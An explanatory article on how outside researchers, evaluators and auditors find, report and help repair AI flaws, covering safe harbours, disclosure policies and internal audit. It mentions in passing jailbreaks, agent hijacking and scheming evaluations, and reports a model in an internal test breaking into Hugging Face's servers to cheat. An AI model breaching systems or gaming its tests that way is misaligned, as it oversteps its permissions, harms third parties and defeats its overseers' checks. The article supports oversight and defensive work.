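# Authorised outside governance of AI systems: how external parties find, review and help repair failures

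## What outside discovery, review and repair of AI systems means

People outside an AI company can look for failures in its systems, assess its claims about their safety, and help fix the problems they find. Some are academics who test a chatbot on their own initiative, while others work for government institutes that examine a model before public release. Their work is authorised when a developer, a contract or a law permits them to test or inspect a system within a stated scope. Software companies have dealt with outside security researchers in roughly this way for decades, and auditors have examined company accounts for much longer. The practice is new in AI and takes much of its vocabulary from those older fields.

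### Models, systems and who controls them

A model is a very large set of numbers. A developer trains it by adjusting those numbers on data until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. A system is the model together with everything a company puts around it, such as standing instructions, filters, a database and the screen the user types into. The developer controls changes to the model. The deployer uses the model in a product or service, and often cannot change the model itself. Many companies do both jobs. The closest term to "developer" in the EU's AI Act is "provider", but the definition that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name.

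One model can be used in many products. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they need to know which of these a report concerns before they can fix anything. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fault in one can affect every application that depends on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) likens this to a badly made part that goes into many cars or aeroplanes.

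Repairs can spread by the same route. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for examining developers first because a safety improvement "upstream", in the model, improves many "downstream" products at once. This applies only to faults in the model. If a deployer's own instructions cause the failure, retraining the model will not fix it. Longpre and colleagues also describe "universal" flaws that affect many developers' systems. The person who finds one has to notify each company separately, because recipients of reports do not pass them on by default.

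A flaw, in their definition, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy, explicit or implicit, about safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Because the policy can be implicit, a developer cannot dismiss a report on the grounds that no written rule forbids the behaviour. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone is hurt. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though Longpre and colleagues limit the term to events that have already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard" and security specialists call them a "vulnerability", and "flaw" covers both.

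### From permission to publication

The work has eight steps: permission, access, discovery, report, review, repair, retest and publication. Most of the sequence comes from software security. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled software vulnerability reports since 1988, sets out a process of discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. Permission and access are separate steps in AI because many leading models run only on their developers' servers, and outsiders cannot get a copy to take apart.

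To see how the steps connect, suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers parents' questions about children's medicines. The company is the deployer, and another firm trained the model. The chatbot gives correct doses in English, but in Swahili it sometimes writes "tablespoon" instead of "teaspoon", which triples the dose.

*Permission.* A pharmacist who speaks Swahili wants to test the chatbot. The deployer has published a policy that lets outsiders question the chatbot about made-up patients but forbids them to access real patients' records. Such policies may include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or suspend people who test in good faith within the rules. The deployer gives the pharmacist a written scope, but can authorise only what it controls. She also needs the developer's permission to probe the underlying model directly.

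*Access.* The deployer gives her a test account and tells her which version she is using. She has black-box access, which means she sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access would also let her examine the model's internal workings, but she does not need that to spot a wrong dose.

*Discovery.* She puts 200 questions to the chatbot in each language and checks the answers against a standard dosing guide. Thirty of the Swahili answers are wrong, and none of the English ones are. This is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. Ordinary questions from a worried parent are enough to produce the errors, so she doesn't need a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. She has a record of every question and answer.

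*Report.* From the record she writes a flaw report, a structured account that lets someone else reproduce the flaw, rate it and act on it. Her report lists the product, version, date, exact wording, error rate and likely victims. She sends it to the deployer, with a copy to the developer because she cannot tell whether the flaw is in the product or the model. If neither had answered, she could have gone to a coordinator, a body like CERT/CC that brings the parties together.

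During review, the deployer's staff repeat the pharmacist's questions and get the same errors. They rank the flaw above the others in their queue because it could lead to a child being poisoned. Then they put the questions to the model without their own instructions, and the errors persist. They report this to the developer, who confirms it and warns the other medical services that use the same model. Without that warning, the pharmacist's discovery would protect only one company's customers.

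A *repair* is any change that removes a flaw or limits its harm, including withdrawing the system. The developer needs a few weeks to retrain the model. Meanwhile, the deployer stops the chatbot from giving doses in Swahili and shows the number of a pharmacy line instead. Both the retraining and the temporary restriction are repairs. When the developer delivers the new version, it includes a note of what it changed.

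The pharmacist *retests* the model with her old questions and new ones the developer has never seen, in case the retraining fixed only the examples in her report. She also tests it in English again, since a change to a model can break something that used to work. If she finds errors, the case goes back to repair. CERT/CC's scheme also provides for the person who reported a vulnerability to confirm the fix.

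*Publication.* Once the affected services have moved to the new version, the pharmacist and the two companies publish what happened. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected parties first and the public after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC justifies the delay on the grounds that early news would help attackers while no fix exists. That reasoning is weak in the dosing case, because attackers have little to gain, while parents are at risk every day and can protect themselves as soon as they know. It might well be right to warn the public on the first day and publish the technical details later. Software practices do not always suit AI flaws, and the timing of publication may be one example.

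Real cases return to earlier steps and stall more often than this one. CERT/CC describes disclosure as a process in which each participant keeps asking what to do with the new knowledge and who else needs it, until no further action is needed and everyone who needs the information has it.

### Invited and uninvited, before harm and after

If the pharmacist had run the same 200 questions without permission, her results would have been just as true, but her legal position would have been different. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) records that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising algorithm received a demand to stop, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Authorisation also covers only an agreed scope. A tester who has permission to question a chatbot but then opens patients' files has gone outside that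 scope, whatever the motive.

Uninvited work is still valuable. The standard example is *Gender Shades* (2018), an outside study of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to Raji and colleagues, until that study the US government's standards institute (NIST) regularly tested face recognition systems without measuring how results differed between demographic groups. Despite its privileged access, NIST had therefore missed for years that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

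Outside work also differs in its timing. Some outsiders search for flaws before anyone is harmed. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test unreleased models, found safety problems that developers then dealt with before launch. Other outsiders do incident response, which means explaining an event after it has happened, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does when it analyses self-driving car crashes.

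Preventive work can happen before or after release. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) calls for involving outsiders during development, before deployment and after it, partly because users have often discovered what a model can do only after its release. The pharmacist's work was preventive even though the product she tested was already on the market. If a child had already swallowed the wrong dose, the companies would also have had to find out who else had received the same advice.

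### Who the outsiders are

The pharmacist is a volunteer researcher. She picks her own question and nobody pays her, so she is free to investigate things a company would rather she didn't, though usually with no more access than a customer. Some paid testers collect bug bounties, which are payments for each valid flaw they report. Others test under contract, following a brief the company has written.

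Evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, measure what a model can do or how it behaves. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Auditing is different, at least in principle, because auditors examine an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and give others assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues propose using "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a model or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" for either or both. Government institutes may do any of these things, and can also draw on knowledge that few private bodies have, for instance about biological weapons.

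These labels describe jobs better than they describe organisations. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and finds it odd that well-known papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't separate them. METR does both. It produces new facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed evidence, much of it produced by Anthropic, when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both. The skills may have little in common, since someone who can quickly break a model is not obviously the right person to judge a long argument that the model is safe. The argument for combining them is that a reviewer who cannot run tests has to take the developer's figures on trust.

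Outside parties also differ in how independent they are of the company. By convention, a company's audit of its own products is "first party", an audit by a customer or someone the customer hires is "second party", and an audit by an ostensibly independent body is "third party". Raji and colleagues think a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and need do little afterwards. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who controls the choice of systems, the questions and the release of the findings.

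### Where the practice came from

Outside discovery of software flaws goes back to at least 1983, when Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. CERT/CC opened in 1988, after the Morris worm spread across the early internet. In 1995 Netscape started a bounty programme for a test version of its browser. Large technology companies now routinely run such programmes. Google said it paid more than $17 million to 747 researchers in 2025.

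Inspection and financial audit also offer precedents for outside review of AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* models its proposal on the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began with steam boilers, and urges governments and companies to set up similar bodies for AI before the first disaster. Financial audit shows how outside review can fail. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned both audit and consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

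Early proposals for AI drew on both lines. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) combined third-party auditing, red team exercises, bounties for bias and safety problems, and incident sharing. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) explained that when a developer cannot publish everything, an auditor could see the restricted information and then either vouch for the developer's claims or release the information in anonymised or aggregated form. Twitter tried a bounty for algorithmic bias in 2021, and in January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, published a study of whether bounties could work for social harms as well as for security bugs.

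Raji and colleagues then looked for evidence in older fields, comparing thirteen audit schemes in areas ranging from organic food to nursing homes. They examined how each scheme selects its targets, how it keeps auditors independent, what access and protection auditors have, who accredits them, and what must happen after an audit. Every scheme gave its auditors some way to see confidential information. Outsiders who examined AI products mostly had no such access, which Raji and colleagues consider the field's most significant weakness. Their examples were largely systems that make decisions about people, in hiring, policing or advertising, and the audits they had in mind compared a product with stated expectations.

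A year later the focus had shifted to large language models. Anderljung and colleagues used the term "external scrutiny" for involving people the developer does not employ, both to verify what developers say and to uncover what they have missed. They set six requirements: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. The searching attitude departs most from the audit tradition. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model, so they wanted outsiders to behave more like scientists than like auditors with a checklist. By late 2023 Britain had also put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce, and fifteen companies had signed White House commitments that called for outside red teaming.

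The terms "external scrutiny", "third-party assessment", "auditing", "assurance" and "flaw disclosure" overlap, and people often use them interchangeably. Bogen thinks this causes practical problems, and gives red teaming as an example. A company that wants to find unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who can use the system freely in realistic situations. If it wants to know whether one particular safeguard holds, it may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol. Both exercises are called red teaming, so a company can commission the wrong one and get sound results that don't answer its question.

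## Why internal testing needs outside parties, and what it does better

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that developers carried out most red teaming of their own general-purpose systems, and that various faults had escaped it. A developer that wanted to catch more faults could hire more testers, so the case for outside parties depends on what they add that a larger internal team would not.

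### What outsiders add

Internal testers work for the company that wants to sell the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also mention groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, go further and argue that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. Hiring more internal testers does little to solve this, because they have the same employer. However, the evidence for this argument is weaker than the reasoning. Williams and Scurrell rely on past incidents and on comparisons with aviation, medicines and financial audit, and do not compare developers that used outside testers with developers that didn't. An outsider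 who depends on a developer for fees or access may also have a conflict of interest.

A second argument for outside testing is that it can bring in a wider range of people. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Williams and Scurrell connect such failures with internal red teams made up mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for problems they can imagine having themselves. A security researcher may recognise a prompt as manipulation when a child would take it for ordinary conversation. A developer could hire child psychologists instead of using outsiders, but few companies will ever employ someone like the Swahili-speaking pharmacist who tested the medicines chatbot, let alone her equivalent for every language and subject. Outside testers don't always bring a different view, however. The interim report warned that red teamers may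 not represent the public, and a testing firm full of former AI engineers would probably have many of the same blind spots as an internal team.

Outsiders also add capacity. Longpre and colleagues point out that far more potential testers work outside a developer than inside it, and that they can respond quickly when a new problem appears. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. In 2025 its US counterpart, CAISI, combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks AI agents, and got past the protections on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time. OpenAI's internal team had not found these flaws, though a larger one might have. The company fixed them within one business day.

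Some arguments about capacity are reasons to improve internal work. Williams and Scurrell cite figures showing that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they use. The obvious remedy is for the others to start monitoring, though outside testers could cover part of the gap.

Outside evaluators can see into several companies at once, which an internal team cannot do however many people it hires. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, so nobody sees all of them. An evaluator who works with several developers can recognise the same weakness in each. Brundage and colleagues also expect such evaluators to carry good safeguards from one company to another. They can do so only if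 their contracts let them share what they learn and most developers take part. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some take part, responsible companies will bear the costs of auditing while the weakest ones go unexamined.

The last argument for outside testing is credibility. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 American adults, found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Gallup found majority support for independent expert testing a year earlier. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry mainly served the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

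People may want a review and still not trust its result. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% did not know enough to have an opinion. Business customers may have more practical uses for a review. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies without their own safety experts could rely on a shared audit, and that without such an audit a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one for less money. These benefits depend on the review being competent, because a poor one would make people more confident without making them safer.

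### The industry's own account

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three functions for third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In *confirmation*, an assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun tests, especially where a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. The assessor may also review the design of the tests, for example by asking whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. An assessor can also review the developer's whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Each method has gaps. A review of test design will not catch an error in how someone ran the test, and a review of documents covers the safeguards as designed, which may differ from how they operate.

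In *robustness* work, assessors use their own methods to check whether the developer's conclusion still holds. METR uses its own tasks to measure whether a model can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Assessors may also attack the safeguards as a malicious user would.

In *supplementation*, outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra hands. A biosecurity specialist might design tests for the company's own staff to use.

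The medicines chatbot shows how much the choice of function matters. An assessor hired for confirmation would repeat the company's English tests, get the same good results, and miss the Swahili errors. One hired for robustness could choose to test in Swahili. A pharmacist hired for supplementation could write Swahili tests for the company, but the company would still run them and decide what to do about the results.

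The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. It lets developers decide when an assessment is appropriate and allows sufficiently independent internal staff to carry out open-ended testing. The independence it stresses is mostly independence of method, which fits the arguments about capacity and the range of testers but does less to address the commercial conflict of interest.

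### Who notices failures

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined who had detected real AI failures. It started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 after excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation, copyright disputes and other unsuitable cases. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of the 480, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings had revealed the other 456.

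Mumtaz and colleagues also searched the incident reports and database entries for evidence that companies had met legal and voluntary requirements. One was Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. They found at least partial compliance in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents and 5.3% of the others. They found high or moderate alignment with NIST's voluntary risk framework in 95.8% of the internally detected incidents and 58.1% of the others.

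The 95% figure probably overstates the share of failures that outsiders detect. A company that finds a failure and quietly fixes it may never tell anyone, and Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably contains too few such cases. Nobody knows what fraction of internally detected incidents becomes public, but if it were one in a hundred, the 24 in the sample would represent 2,400, about five times the number that outsiders detected.

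The compliance results also come from a small sample of 24 cases, and companies that monitor their systems well may be better run in other ways. The method creates part of the gap under Article 72, because Mumtaz and colleagues counted how an incident came to light as one sign of compliance. The sample also starts in 2020, but the EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024.

Most of the 456 detections did not come from authorised testing either. A journalist who reports a wrongful arrest, for example, has noticed a harm after it happened. The study is a good reason for companies to make it easy for the public to report problems, but it offers little evidence about whether invited testers prevent them.

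In Microsoft's internal records, by contrast, automated monitors caught most incidents involving generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people reported the other 38.3%, compared with only 13.7% in other cloud services. These people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so outside parties reported less than 38.3% of the generative AI incidents.

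The two datasets cover different kinds of failure. Most of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues classified were problems such as poor performance or failed deployments, which a monitor can measure. When a model gave bad answers, it was often users who reported them. Sidhu and colleagues add that some harms are so widely spread that developers and deployers may be unable to detect them unless the people affected report them. Internal monitoring seems to work best for failures that show up in a company's own measurements, and outsiders seem to matter more when the damage doesn't show up there.

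### Estimating what both teams missed

Incident records contain only what somebody noticed. Testers can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered using capture-recapture, a method from biology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then count the marked ones in the next catch. Many recaptures suggest a small population. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied the method's use in software, where an average inspection found only 57% of the defects.

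Suppose an internal team finds 40 flaws in a model. An outside team searches separately and finds 30, including 12 that the internal team also found.

| | Outside team found | Outside team missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal team found | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Internal team missed | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 30 | 70 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The internal team had already found 12 of the outside team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the internal team has found about 40% of the total. Its 40 flaws then imply a total of 100. The general formula is:

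N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. This gives N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found.

Small samples make the estimate rough. El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations favoured a correction by the statistician Chapman, which gives (41 × 31 / 13) − 1, or about 97. An approximate 95% interval runs from 65 to 129.

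The formula also assumes that both teams examine the same version of the model and can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. One team finding a flaw must not make the other any more or less likely to find it. The teams may differ in skill, but each flaw must be as easy to find as any other.

Shared methods make the estimate too low. If both teams work from the same published list of jailbreaks, more of the flaws they find will be the same. Suppose the overlap rises from 12 flaws to 20. The estimated total falls to 60, and the developer concludes that only ten flaws remain undiscovered, although the model has not changed.

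Differences in how hard flaws are to find have the same effect. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each team has a 60% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team would find 35 flaws, about 18.5 of which the other team would also find, and the formula would give a total of only 66. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the remaining faults in software because its assumptions do not fully hold.

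Different methods can push the estimate the other way. If the teams concentrate on different kinds of flaw and find only six flaws in common, the formula gives 200. Methods can differ widely in what they find. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells code-scanning software, an AI model found all of the SQL injection flaws on the scanner's own list, but only 8% of those involving resource limits. A developer should still want teams with different methods, because together they will find more flaws, even though the estimate becomes less reliable.

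There may be flaws that neither team can find. If nobody tests in Swahili, the estimate leaves out flaws that appear only in Swahili. A bad estimate may also look normal. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions all three had missed. In one simulation, the other logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one log could not record. The 95% intervals then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, but were barely wider than before.

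A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep testing. It is harder to justify stopping because the estimate is low, especially when the two teams have similar backgrounds. The internal team could not have calculated the estimate from its own list of 40 alone. A second internal team could supply the comparison, but it would be more likely than an outside team to share the first team's tools and habits.

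### What internal testing does better

Internal testers can start while a model is still in training and relatively easy to change. They can examine versions that the public will never use, and they know which data, filters and earlier repairs might explain a strange result. During one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help it cheat. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity internally, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, but a tester with an ordinary ChatGPT account would not have seen it.

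Employees can also act on what they find. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team that looks for ways to hijack the company's browser agent, so that staff can patch the weaknesses before attackers use them. An internal team can run an attack, change the system and try again without waiting for anyone to read a report. Keeping a test secret helps when it involves weapons knowledge or an unrepaired security hole, since fewer people can leak the details, but it also makes it easier for a company to withhold an embarrassing result.

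Internal testers know more partly because they have more access, which a company can extend to outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such assessments have so far been short, with few evaluators and a narrow scope.

### Internal audit

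A company can get some independence without outside parties by setting up an internal audit function. This function examines how the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board, which gives it some distance from the managers whose work it checks. Internal auditing dates from the 1930s and is standard in listed companies and finance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how AI developers could adopt it. An internal auditor might find out whether a red team's warning reached the people who approved the release, and whether they had the power to stop it.

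Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people invent new jailbreaks. Audits of the surrounding systems examine areas such as access controls, logging and incident response. They stay valid longer, and experienced IT auditors already have many of the skills they require. Governance audits examine who makes decisions and how warnings reach them. They cost the least and stay valid longest, but give no direct evidence of what the model can do.

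Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company that audits once a year could release three models between audits. More frequent or continuous auditing would help, but it would interrupt development teams more often. The company also has to decide who does the work. A chief audit executive on the staff could bring in outside specialists and limit the most sensitive information to a few people. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they don't have to use an outside provider.

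Internal audit can protect testers from a manager who wants a quick approval. It is less useful when the board itself wants the launch. Gomez and colleagues recognise that genuine independence may be difficult in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Internal auditors also cannot compare their employer with its competitors from the inside, and the public has only the company's word that the auditors did a good job.

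### Delay, noise, security and responsibility

Outside review before a release takes time, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that fully repeating a developer's tests requires a lot of staff time and computing power. But much of the work can happen earlier or later. A review of test design is most useful before the tests begin, audits of governance need not hold up a particular model, and testing after release causes no delay. In June 2026 the security company Zenity reported a flaw that let attackers set up an invisible agent, and OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within days, according to SecurityWeek. If a model may have crossed a danger threshold, delaying its release may be the purpose of the review.

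Outsiders also produce weak or repetitive reports. The Forum says that assessors vary in quality and that, without technical standards, their results are hard to compare. Internal monitoring also produces false alarms. Chen and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 11.0% for generative AI incidents at Microsoft, against 3.8% for other services. Developers can reduce the number of unhelpful reports by telling testers about known flaws and what counts as a violation, but someone still has to read the reports that come in.

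Recent cases support the security objection. According to OpenAI, AISI stopped evaluations involving OpenAI models in late July 2026 after its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. A day later the testing company Irregular notified OpenAI of another incident. But the break-in at Hugging Face began with a test OpenAI ran itself. Dangerous tests need containment wherever they run, and outside testers increase the number of places that need it, which is a reason to control their access carefully.

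The objection about responsibility is stronger, because a developer may use an outside party's approval of a model as an excuse if something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues see it as an advantage that an audit could help a company show in court that it had taken reasonable care, but this might also tempt a company to buy the least demanding audit that a court would accept. Enron had an outside auditor, and that did not prevent its accounting fraud. A partial answer is for the developer to make the safety claim and remain answerable for it, while the reviewer reports only what it examined and whether the evidence supports the claim.

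### A division of labour

Internal teams are best placed to do most of the routine work, such as testing during training, monitoring live systems and making repairs. Internal auditors can check that this work happens and tell the board when it doesn't. Outside parties are scarcer, so they should focus on work for which a company's own staff have a conflict of interest or lack the necessary knowledge. They can check the claims on which a release depends, attack safeguards with their own methods, test how systems work for users unlike the company's staff, and compare developers. The amount of outside work a model needs depends on how dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold, while those near or past it may also need robustness testing.

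For the medicines chatbot, the deployer's staff would test doses in every supported language whenever the model changed, and its auditors would check that someone acted on the results. The pharmacist would choose her own questions. Once she had found the Swahili error and confirmed the repair, the deployer could add her questions to its routine tests so that she could look for flaws nobody had thought to test for.

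## Getting permission: safe harbours, terms of use and limits on testing

A lot of red teaming breaks AI companies' rules, though some tests, such as asking a chatbot for a child's dose of a medicine, do not. To find out whether a model will write hate speech or help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask for things the company's usage policy forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. The companies' documents often expressed support for independent research without explaining when it would be allowed.

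### What can stop a good-faith tester

The most immediate risk to researchers is losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and made it hard to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same model.

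Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technical controls on access to copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to a jailbreak, and that uncertainty deters researchers. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and a study of bias or hate speech may not count as security research.

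Testers who get early or deeper access usually sign a contract first. If it contains a non-disclosure clause, they may be unable to tell anyone except the developer about flaws they find. A clause with an end date only delays publication, but without one the developer can block publication indefinitely.

These risks seem to change what people study. In informal discussions, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder attacks, worked on text instead of more provocative images, or shared results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the discussions left out everyone who had been put off testing altogether. That omission probably makes the problem look smaller than it is.

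### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises and that researchers accept a set of duties in return. They wrote the promises for US law and meant them to cover any behaviour that a usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation as well as security holes.

The first promise is a legal safe harbour. The developer undertakes not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, makes no claim under copyright law for getting around its controls, and waives any conflicting terms of service for the research. If someone else sues, the developer will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. It cannot promise more than that, because it has no power to waive another company's rights or protect anyone from prosecution. Generating certain images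 is a crime in some countries whatever the reason, so testing for them safely may require a change in the law.

The second promise is a technical safe harbour, because a researcher with only the first could still lose her account. Under it, the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and does not restrict research because the results might hurt the company. It also offers an access programme with independent review, explains suspensions, hears appeals and restores accounts it suspended by mistake.

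In return, researchers must:

- test only the systems in scope;
- avoid disrupting services or harming users;
- report what they find promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- stop at once if they come across other people's data, report the exposure and delete their copies.

Someone has to decide whether a researcher has kept these rules. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a finding could also judge the person who found it. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was to remove this power. Under their scheme, a researcher would have to be able to justify her conduct in court afterwards. For account access, they suggested that universities, charities or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research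 Resource approve researchers in advance. Each approving body would get its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. A developer unwilling to share control in this way could at least run an appeals process with published criteria and, preferably, independent reviewers. The weakness of advance approval is that a developer could pick a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

The main worry about safe harbours is that criminals would call themselves researchers. For the legal promise, this worry seems overstated. Someone who uses a jailbreak to commit fraud has broken the rules and gets no protection, and would probably have broken the terms of service anyway. The technical promise is more difficult because a company has to decide about an account immediately, while a court can review the whole record months later. If the company leaves a suspicious account open and the user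 is trying to make a pathogen, a later finding of bad faith will not undo the disclosure of dangerous information. For most subjects, suspending the account first and restoring it quickly on appeal is a reasonable compromise, though it interrupts honest work. For the few subjects where a single answer could do great damage, requiring approval in advance is safer. These arguments are based on how the rules would work, and there is little data on misuse under such schemes.

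OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading an early draft, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the limits of both remained unclear. Google, Anthropic and Meta also ran bounty programmes, and some had safe harbours, but these covered traditional security problems such as breaking into accounts. Evidence that other developers have since accepted the full proposal is hard to find.

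### What vendors' policies leave out

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from lists kept by the market analyst Gartner. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and the standard files in which websites publish security contacts. They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems.

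The companies fell into three groups. Forty-six were "proactive" and stated which AI reports they would accept. Another 115 were "silent", accepting vulnerability reports without mentioning AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive" and either rejected AI reports or provided no way to submit one. Model developers tended to be proactive, while companies that build applications on other firms' models tended to be silent.

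The policies that did address AI were more likely to cover flaws that resemble ordinary security holes. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it, was in scope 90% of the time, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, 71% of the time. The figure was 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaking and 17% for hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. These figures describe a small minority of companies, because most policies don't mention AI.

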